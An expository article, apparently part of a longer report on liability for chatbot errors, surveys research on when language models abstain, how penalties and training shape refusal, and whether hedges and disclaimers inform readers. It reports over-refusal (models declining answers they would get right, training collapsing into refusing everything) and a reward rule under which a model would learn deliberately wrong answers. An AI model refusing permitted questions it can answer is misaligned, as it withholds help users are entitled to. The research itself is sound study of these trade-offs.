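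The result also depends on how accurate the model is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives figures for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model's first answers were right 91.1% of the time. When it could abstain in a second phase, it did so on 29.2% of the questions it had got wrong and 7.6% of those it had got right. It was fairly selective, but because most of its first answers were right, about 69 of its 95 abstentions withheld a correct answer.

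When Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, it answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the other 63.2%. When they told it never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Forcing it to answer added about 6 correct answers and 56 errors per 100 questions. About nine in ten of the guesses it had withheld would have been wrong, so the 63% refusal rate alone doesn't show that the model refuses too much.

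Forced guesses are an imperfect measure because a new instruction can change the model's answer. Moon found that some comparisons between a model's decisions and its confidence changed noticeably depending on how one treats questions the model answered differently under different prompts.

### Telling frontier models what an error costs

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would adjust to an announced scoring rule. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and stated with each question how they would score abstentions. The confidence thresholds were 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error.

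Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, announcing the rule improved every model's score. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. But all four models refused too little at penalties of 3 and 9, where they scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question.

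The researchers also tried a simple check that doesn't rely on the model to apply a threshold. They asked each question twice, had the same model judge whether the two answers agreed, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" when they didn't. The next table gives the results for prompts that didn't mention scoring. The error rates follow from the published scores, because the score at a penalty of 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of errors.

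| Model | Correct without check (%) | Correct with check (%) | Wrong without check (%) | Wrong with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed roughly two to four errors for each correct answer it removed. It would therefore raise all four models' scores at any penalty above about half a point per error, but lower them if errors carried no penalty.

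Other researchers found almost no response to an announced penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They allowed the models to abstain, announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points per error, and asked them to maximise their expected score. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

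Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models to state their confidence and use it to decide whether to answer. They gave the models the penalty for a wrong answer but left them to work out the confidence threshold it implied. Abstention barely changed as the penalty rose, according to Moon, but scores improved when the researchers applied a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information about their likely errors, but they didn't use it when deciding whether to answer.

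A third result that Moon describes comes from *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). Large models abstained more when instructed to use a higher confidence threshold, but they didn't abstain the right amount. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Unless it had less than a 10% chance of being right on nearly half of the questions, it was refusing too much.

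### A single line that mattered more than the penalty

An instruction about penalties also reminds the model that it may abstain. To separate the two effects, Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three stages in the training of four small open models: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For the main comparison, Moon used 500 short questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

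Each question came with the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues used, at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

At the 75% threshold, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Four other wordings of the prompt, all with a 75% threshold, produced abstention rates of 9%, 10%, 24% and 35%.

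The individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and one was inconsistent on 40%.

Moon tested whether the models made little use of the threshold because they lacked a good estimate of how likely they were to be right. The test showed them their own answer with a probability that it was correct, such as 60% or 80%, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. The test doesn't rule out this explanation for every model, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied on their own assessment of the answer about as much as on the stated probability. But OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability and still made little use of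 the threshold.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead let ordinary software make the decision. Moon did so in four steps:

1. Instruct the model never to abstain, and record its answer.
2. In a new conversation, ask the model whether that answer is true or false, and read off the probability it assigns to "true".
3. Convert this number into a realistic probability of being correct, using answers that someone has already graded.
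4. Show the answer only if the probability is above the threshold.

The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The numbers of correct and wrong answers are approximate, since they come from multiplying average coverage by average accuracy.

| Threshold | Method | Coverage (%) | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
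| 50% | "I abstain" line | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | Outside threshold | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| 75% | "I abstain" line | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 75% | Outside threshold | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| 90% | "I abstain" line | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | Outside threshold | 4 | 4 | Less than 1 |

When forced to answer, the checkpoints were right on about 47 of every 100 questions. At a 50% threshold, models given the "I abstain" line withheld about 27 correct answers per 100 questions that the outside method released, and avoided only 12 errors. An error loses 1 point at this threshold, so the line made the models refuse far too often, and the outside method scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. At 75%, Moon found no clear difference between the two scores. At 90%, where an error loses 9 points, even the 8% of questions that the models still answered when given the line were slightly too many. The models' behaviour barely changed across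 the three thresholds, although the penalty rose.

Raising the outside threshold can only withhold more answers, so it at least responds to the penalty in the right direction. Its weakness is step 3. When Moon calibrated the threshold on the trivia questions and applied it to PopQA at 75%, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had abstained on all of them. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the threshold to the trivia questions made the model too cautious at 75%, though it scored no worse than with the "I abstain" line. A developer who tunes a filter on general knowledge therefore can't assume it will work for questions about local companies or little-known engineers.

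These findings come mainly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. When forced to answer all 1,000 questions, these small models got only 35% to 61% right, so a poor score may reflect ignorance as well as bad decisions. Moon also tested eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above abstaining throughout when given the scoring rule without that line. Larger models may therefore make better decisions, even if they do not follow the threshold closely.

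### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree most over whether models respond to the size of a penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that frontier models do, but Mohamadi and colleagues found almost no response, as did Wang and colleagues. Moon used the same wording as Kalai and colleagues and found no response in small models, so the two studies' results probably differ because they tested different models.

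Wording may explain some of the other differences. Zong and colleagues announced a reward for abstaining as well as a penalty for errors, and found that the reward was the most effective part of their prompt. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward. This fits the weak response to prompts that gave abstention zero points. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that described the rule as a penalty. The type of question may also matter, because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts that a model often doesn't know, whereas a model can try to work out the answer to a mathematics problem.

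The full prompt in *I-CALM* asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.4. The table compares GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA questions under this prompt and under a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Instruction | Coverage (%) | Errors among answers (%) | Errors caught (%) | Correct answers kept (%) |
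|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 53.3 | 5.0 | 99.4 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0 | 22.0 | 87.7 | 46.8 |
| *I-CALM* prompt | 56.4 | 35.5 | 63.6 | 80.8 |

A company might add the plain instruction to its chatbot after a lawyer's warning, and it reduced GPT-5 mini's correct answers by more than half. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70.4% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered only 0.2%.

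Zong and colleagues call this excessive abstention, and for Llama it clearly is. But under their own payoffs, GPT-5 mini scores higher with the plain instruction. Those payoffs mean that a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. Based on the results above, GPT-5 mini would earn 0.45 points per question with the plain instruction, 0.34 with the *I-CALM* prompt and 0.40 by declining everything. It kept far more correct answers with the *I-CALM* prompt, but still answered too often by the rule stated in that prompt. Zong and colleagues rate a prompt by adding the share of errors caught to the share of correct answers kept, so their rating doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

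### How training with a penalty changes a model

Developers can train a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge instead of relying on it to follow an instruction. Two papers from 2024, *R-Tuning* and *Alignment for Honesty*, showed that fine-tuning can do this. These earlier methods used examples, which *R-Tuning* built around the apparent limits of what the model knew, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026).

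More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and a program rewards or penalises them. With a penalty for errors, one common version works like this:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, with permission to say "I don't know".
2. A program compares each reply with the known answer. It gives 1 point for a correct reply, 0 for an abstention, and subtracts the penalty for an error.
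3. The program subtracts from each reply's reward the average reward of the other replies. The result is called the reply's advantage.
4. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model writes four replies to a hard question, of which one is right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know".

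| Reply | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.00 | +3.00 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.33 | −2.33 |
| "I don't know" | −0.33 | +1.67 |

Without a penalty, training discourages "I don't know" and wrong answers equally. A penalty of 3 makes abstaining more likely. On an easier question, the four replies might be three right answers and one "I don't know". The abstention then has an advantage of −1 whatever the penalty, so the model learns to answer. Over thousands of questions, it should learn to abstain on the kinds of question it usually gets wrong and answer the rest.

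### What training costs in correct answers

Mohamadi and colleagues first tested this on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles, once for each of six penalties. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

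The same model solved 77.5% of the puzzles when asked once, and 92.5% when the researchers asked again after each abstention. It was therefore able to solve many of the puzzles it had first declined. A developer could reduce over-refusal by having the model try again after it abstains, though this would take more computing.

The drawback was clearer in mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition problems and tested it on 2,538 others. The figures below for problems declined at a penalty of 1 and correct answers at a penalty of 10 were calculated by subtracting the other outcomes from the total.

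| Penalty in training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | About 6 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 cut errors by almost half and reduced correct answers by only 1 per 100 problems. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per 100 problems but also almost 25 correct answers, about seven for each error avoided. The second increase is worth making only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The model with the higher penalty refuses too much for someone checking homework, but it may not for an engineer who will build something from the result.

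The researchers found a similar trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set on which they had not trained the model.

Terven and colleagues obtained weaker results with factual questions. They trained Qwen3-14B under penalties that depended on a threshold stated in the prompt, then tested it on 2,000 TriviaQA questions at two new thresholds, 65% and 85%. They compared the trained model with two external filters. One used the original model's calibrated estimate of whether its answer was true. The other, a learned selector, was a separate copy of the model trained only to predict whether an answer was correct.

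| Method | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Declined per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the threshold in its prompt | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Filter using the original model's estimate | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. The selector and the simpler filter let through almost the same number of errors, but the selector gave about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions. At the 85% threshold, the simpler filter released only two of its 2,000 answers, both correct, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with an error rate of 11.3%. Both used the same threshold, so poor confidence estimates accounted for many of the answers the simpler filter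 withheld.

The two studies of training differ in scale as well as subject. Terven and colleagues used 504 questions in each reinforcement-learning run, while the other study used 80,000 puzzles. The differences between Terven and colleagues' four versions varied too much from run to run to establish which was best. Training sometimes works better than a filter. Moon notes that the models Mohamadi and colleagues trained for a single penalty did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high.

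None of the methods in the table worked well on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The selector answered 9.5% of them, and strict automatic grading marked 43% of those answers wrong, so it scored lower than if it had abstained on every question. Strict grading was part of the problem. One of the researchers reviewed 150 replies from the two question sets with help from ChatGPT and found that the automatic grader had marked 40 correct replies wrong. If a grader makes such mistakes during training, it penalizes the model for correct answers, and the model may learn to withhold them.

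### When a model stops answering altogether

In the puzzle experiment, a training penalty of 20 made the model decline everything. A model that can solve many puzzles with near certainty would do better to answer those, but it is difficult to train a model out of always declining. If every reply to a question is "I don't know", every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero too. Training then doesn't favor any reply over another, and there are no right answers to reinforce.

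Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), whom Moon cites, also found that training of this kind can lead a model to abstain every time. They attribute this to the simultaneous loss of the reward signal and the term that normally pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour.

The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. After about 80 training steps, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it declined only 10% of them, but still more than 95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning which puzzles to decline and had not lost its ability to solve them. Stopping training at step 80 would have produced a model that refused almost everything.

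A model can also refuse too little, because training can't reward it for saying "I don't know" if it never does. Terven and colleagues scored a correct answer as 1 minus the threshold and an error as minus the threshold, so raising the threshold lowers the reward for every answer by the same amount. When all the replies to a question are answers, the subtraction in step 3 cancels that change, and the model learns nothing from the higher penalty for errors. Terven and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues, who varied the reward for abstaining and the earlier training, also ran into limits on how widely a model explores possible replies in open-ended tasks.

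Several methods reduce the risk of constant abstention:

- **A moderate penalty.** In the puzzle experiment, penalties of 1, 2 and 5 produced selective abstention without the collapse.
- **A filter outside the model.** The model goes on generating answers, so a developer can loosen the threshold without retraining it.
- **A chain of models.** Mohamadi and colleagues passed each question that a cautious model declined to a less cautious one. On the mathematics problems, this gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. The last model in the chain had no penalty for errors, however, so the chain recovers correct answers by also accepting some wrong ones.

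Training a single model to adjust to whatever penalty it is told is harder. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, and their model adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly. Moon trained OLMo 3 on thresholds of 50% and 90% and tested it on others. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. It also declined about 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and for which its calibrated confidence was above 75%.

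A short instruction undid most of this caution. At a 75% threshold, the trained model answered 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. Training on four thresholds instead of two made its decisions much more consistent, but the same instruction still removed most of its abstentions. In a smaller test on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the original two-threshold training did improve the score at 75%, so the failures on OLMo 3 do not rule out the method.

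### From a legal penalty to a model's answers

A legal penalty falls on the developer, so it affects a model's answers only if the developer changes the prompt, the training or the software around the model. A developer that expects each error to cost three times as much as a correct answer earns may want a 75% confidence threshold, but the experiments suggest it would have trouble producing one. In Moon's tests, abstention ranged from 9% to 91% depending on the wording of the prompt that announced this threshold.

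A developer that can't accurately set how confident a model must be before it answers has to risk either too many wrong answers or too many refusals. If fines for wrong answers are large and nobody penalises refusals, too many refusals are safer for the developer. Fragile training adds to this pressure, because if users can switch off a model's caution by asking for a short reply, a developer worried about lawsuits may also add an external filter. The model and the filter together could then withhold answers that one of them alone would have released.

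The choice also depends on which company the law holds responsible, since a business that only deploys a chatbot may be unable to retrain it. An airline might do little more than edit the chatbot's instructions, and GPT-5 mini gave fewer than half as many correct answers when it was given the plain instruction to say "I don't know". A rule that holds only the deploying business liable is therefore likely to cause more over-refusal than one that also holds the developer liable.

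But a company can reduce errors without losing many correct answers if it can estimate confidence well. The learned selector shows this for trivia, and the results for a penalty of 1 show it for mathematics. Asking a question twice needs no training, and it removed at least a third of the errors of every frontier model Kalai and colleagues tried it on. A moderate legal penalty could make such measures worthwhile for the company. The mathematics results suggest that under a very high penalty, the company would give up several correct answers for every further error it avoids.

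All of these experiments used questions with answers that a program could check, but many legal claims concern statements that can't be checked this way. To train a model not to accuse Ruth Pellow falsely, a developer would need a large set of accusations against little-known people and a reliable record of which ones were true. Without that data, the developer might teach the model to decline any question about misconduct by a private person, even one that a public court judgment would answer.

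## Do hedges tell readers how reliable an answer is?

A model that is unsure can answer anyway and say that it is unsure. Readers then get the correct answers that abstention would withhold, and can decide whether to check them. But this only helps if the model hedges the answers that are most likely to be wrong and readers act on the hedges. Studies have found that language models are bad at choosing which answers to hedge. Readers do respond to hedges, but general warnings seem to affect them much less.

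### Why the same warning on every answer is uninformative

The model from the 100-question example gets 68 questions right if it answers them all. A reader who knows this should be 68% confident in any answer before reading it. The table shows how confident she should be after reading it under each of four policies.

| Policy | Correct among hedged answers | Correct among unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|
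| Same warning on all 100 answers | 68% | (none) |
| Hedges on 50 answers chosen at random | 68% | 68% |
| Hedges on the 30% group | 30% | 84% |
| Hedges on the 30% and 70% groups | 50% | 95% |

Under the first two policies, the reader learns nothing about any particular answer. The general rule is

odds of an error after a hedge = odds before × P(hedge | wrong) / P(hedge | correct).

If the model hedges only the 30% group, a hedge appears on 21 of the 32 wrong answers and 9 of the 68 correct ones. A hedge is therefore about five times as likely on a wrong answer as on a correct one, and the odds of an error rise from 32:68 for all answers to 21:9 for hedged ones. A warning on every answer is equally likely on both kinds, so it doesn't change the odds.

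A general warning can still inform someone who thought chatbots were nearly always right. It might lower her confidence from 95% to 68%, but it would do so for all 100 answers, including the 40 for which 95% is justified.

### Comparing a model's words with its confidence

Researchers can test hedges against accuracy, by counting how often hedged and unhedged answers are correct. They can also test them against the model's own confidence, which they usually estimate by asking the same question many times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, took the second approach and called the property they measured faithfulness. For each answer,

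faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average covers all the claims in the answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give a claim, judging only by its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict the claim. Another language model estimates both, and its estimates broadly agreed with human judgments.

Suppose a model names Manchester as Ruth Pellow's university in 20% of its answers. The flat statement "She took her doctorate at Manchester" has a decisiveness of 100%, so its faithfulness is 0.2. If readers take "Possibly Manchester, but that is little more than a guess" to mean 25%, that reply has a faithfulness of 0.95.

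Yona and colleagues tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions. They averaged the scores over ten equal bands of confidence so that a model could not do well just by being confident in most of its answers. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none hedged. When the researchers asked for hedges, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set and GPT-4 reached 0.63, but every other score stayed below 0.60. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and left inconsistent ones unhedged.

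A model can get a high average score on this scale without hedging the right answers, a weakness that matters for legal incentives. If a model worded every answer to sound 50% likely, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence would be 0.25, and the model would score 0.75. This is higher than any score in the study, although the hedges would be as uninformative as a disclaimer. A tester therefore also has to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

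### Prompts and rewriting

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their answers often sounded certain even when their confidence was very low. The best of several simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

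The researchers then tried prompts that described the model as highly aware of the limits of its own knowledge and gave examples of hedging phrases. To find out which part helped, they also tested prompts without the description. These are the results on PopQA, using prompts that GPT-4o wrote:

| Model | Simple request | Hedging instructions only | Hedging and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
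| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the hedging instructions. None of the scores exceeds the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging everything equally, so some of the gain may come from softer wording throughout. Human judges preferred the new replies to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, and accuracy hardly changed. But a preference for hedged replies doesn't show that the hedges were on the answers that needed them.

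Liu and colleagues also found that some methods for aligning confidence with accuracy made hedges less faithful. Two of these methods lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The two goals can conflict when a model is consistently wrong. If it incorrectly names Manchester in all 20 repeated answers, an unhedged answer is faithful to its belief, but a hedge would better reflect its chance of being correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also treats faithfulness and factual calibration as separate properties. Calibrated honesty requires both, so a faithfulness score alone doesn't fully test it.

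Other researchers adjust the wording after the model has answered, or train the model to hedge better:

- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a finished answer to match a separate estimate of confidence. It did better than prompting across several models and tests. Its hedges can only be as good as the estimate, and the most reliable estimate required repeated sampling, which is expensive.
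- Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned models to hedge in line with their uncertainty, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that this improved the calibration of their hedges.

These methods have not solved the problem. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026) still described hedging phrases as frequent in model output but an unreliable guide to the model's certainty.

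### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a text linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained a model using simulated forecasts because collecting human ones during training would be costly. The model improved the calibration of real people's forecasts, and its accuracy matched or exceeded that of strong models trained for factual accuracy. The benefit carried over to scientific questions outside the training data.

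A simpler approach is to reward the model for stating its confidence as a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is

R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score.

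| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 0.99 |
| Correct | 50% | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 50% | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 |

If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The model gets its highest average score, p², by reporting q = p. Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For Pellow's doctorate, "Manchester" at 20% scores 0.04 on average and "Leeds" at 15% scores about 0.02. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% scores nothing, though it would be perfect under the plain Brier score.

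Not every proper scoring rule would work in its place. The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error. Under it, a guess honestly given 20% confidence would earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers. Damani and colleagues proved that suitably bounded scoring rules avoid this.

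The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained the same model with the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table also gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

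| Measure | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC on HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC on six other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The ordinary model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, the same as its error rate, as happens when a model states near certainty on every answer. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made the stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy again hardly changed.

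Most of the improvement came from the reward. Stopping the RLCR model from analysing its uncertainty raised its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.09, while asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its error only to 0.34.

The model trained with RLCR still had a large calibration error on unfamiliar questions (0.21), and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. RLCR also gives the model no incentive to abstain, because an answer with honestly stated confidence receives a reward of at least zero on average, however unlikely it is to be correct. A developer would need to add a confidence threshold to withhold poor guesses.

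RLCR also produces percentages. If a developer prefers everyday language, as OpenAI does, someone has to decide which words stand for 70%. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Readers notice such phrases, but "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" sound almost interchangeable and still differed by 16 points.

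### What readers do with a hedge

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges help people reach correct answers. Its 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

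| Group | Agreed with the AI (%) | Answered correctly (%) | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8 | 72.8 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6 | 67.9 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 | Not asked |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and increased their accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI did best, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

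The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was correct. Hedges worked as reminders to check, with people in the first-person group reporting that they did their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The experiment shows that people respond to hedges, but not how much they would gain from hedges that identify likely errors.

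*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) came closer to testing this. Across several experiments, 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. On multiple-choice and trivia questions, the models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence contained information about likely errors that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

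Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

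However, matching the words to the model's confidence did not improve readers' own answers. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice questions. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge can show readers that an answer is doubtful, but it doesn't give them a better one. The participants in the medical experiment could search the web, which may be why even random hedges helped them.

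Links to sources may be a useful addition to hedges. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones, though by less than explanations did.

### Do people heed general warnings?

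The evidence on general warnings is weaker, but little of it suggests that they work well. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain, rashes and a child's fever. Seven replies carried a disclaimer. The disclaimers' effect on people's stated willingness to seek a second opinion was mixed across conversations. Participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, but 36% still judged a wrong reply about a headache with visual disturbance to be accurate.

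Participants also tended to see the chatbot as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative, which seems to conflict with the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The conversations differed in accuracy, tone and disclaimers at the same time, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey could not isolate the effect of any one feature. It also measured only what people said they would do.

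Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position of the disclaimer in a small exploratory survey of 52 people. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.26 out of 5 when it was a banner at the top and 3.40 when it was in bold at the end, but the differences between positions were not statistically significant. They rated its influence at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are a doubtful measure of its effect. The comments are more informative. Some participants took the warning as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted it more as a result.

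Telling people to be suspicious does not reliably help either. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. The instruction improved performance in one experiment and had no effect or a slightly negative one in the other three.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that models have added fewer and fewer warnings to medical advice, although one might expect more if companies feared being sued over bad advice. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onwards 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", which describe the model in general, even though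 it adds them to only some replies.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, included such a disclaimer in 26.3% of its replies. The share averaged 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, was an exception to the decline, with a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies.

The older disclaimers did not always appear where a mistake would be dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of replies about mental health but only 0.3% of replies about the safety of medicines, such as questions about a maximum dose.

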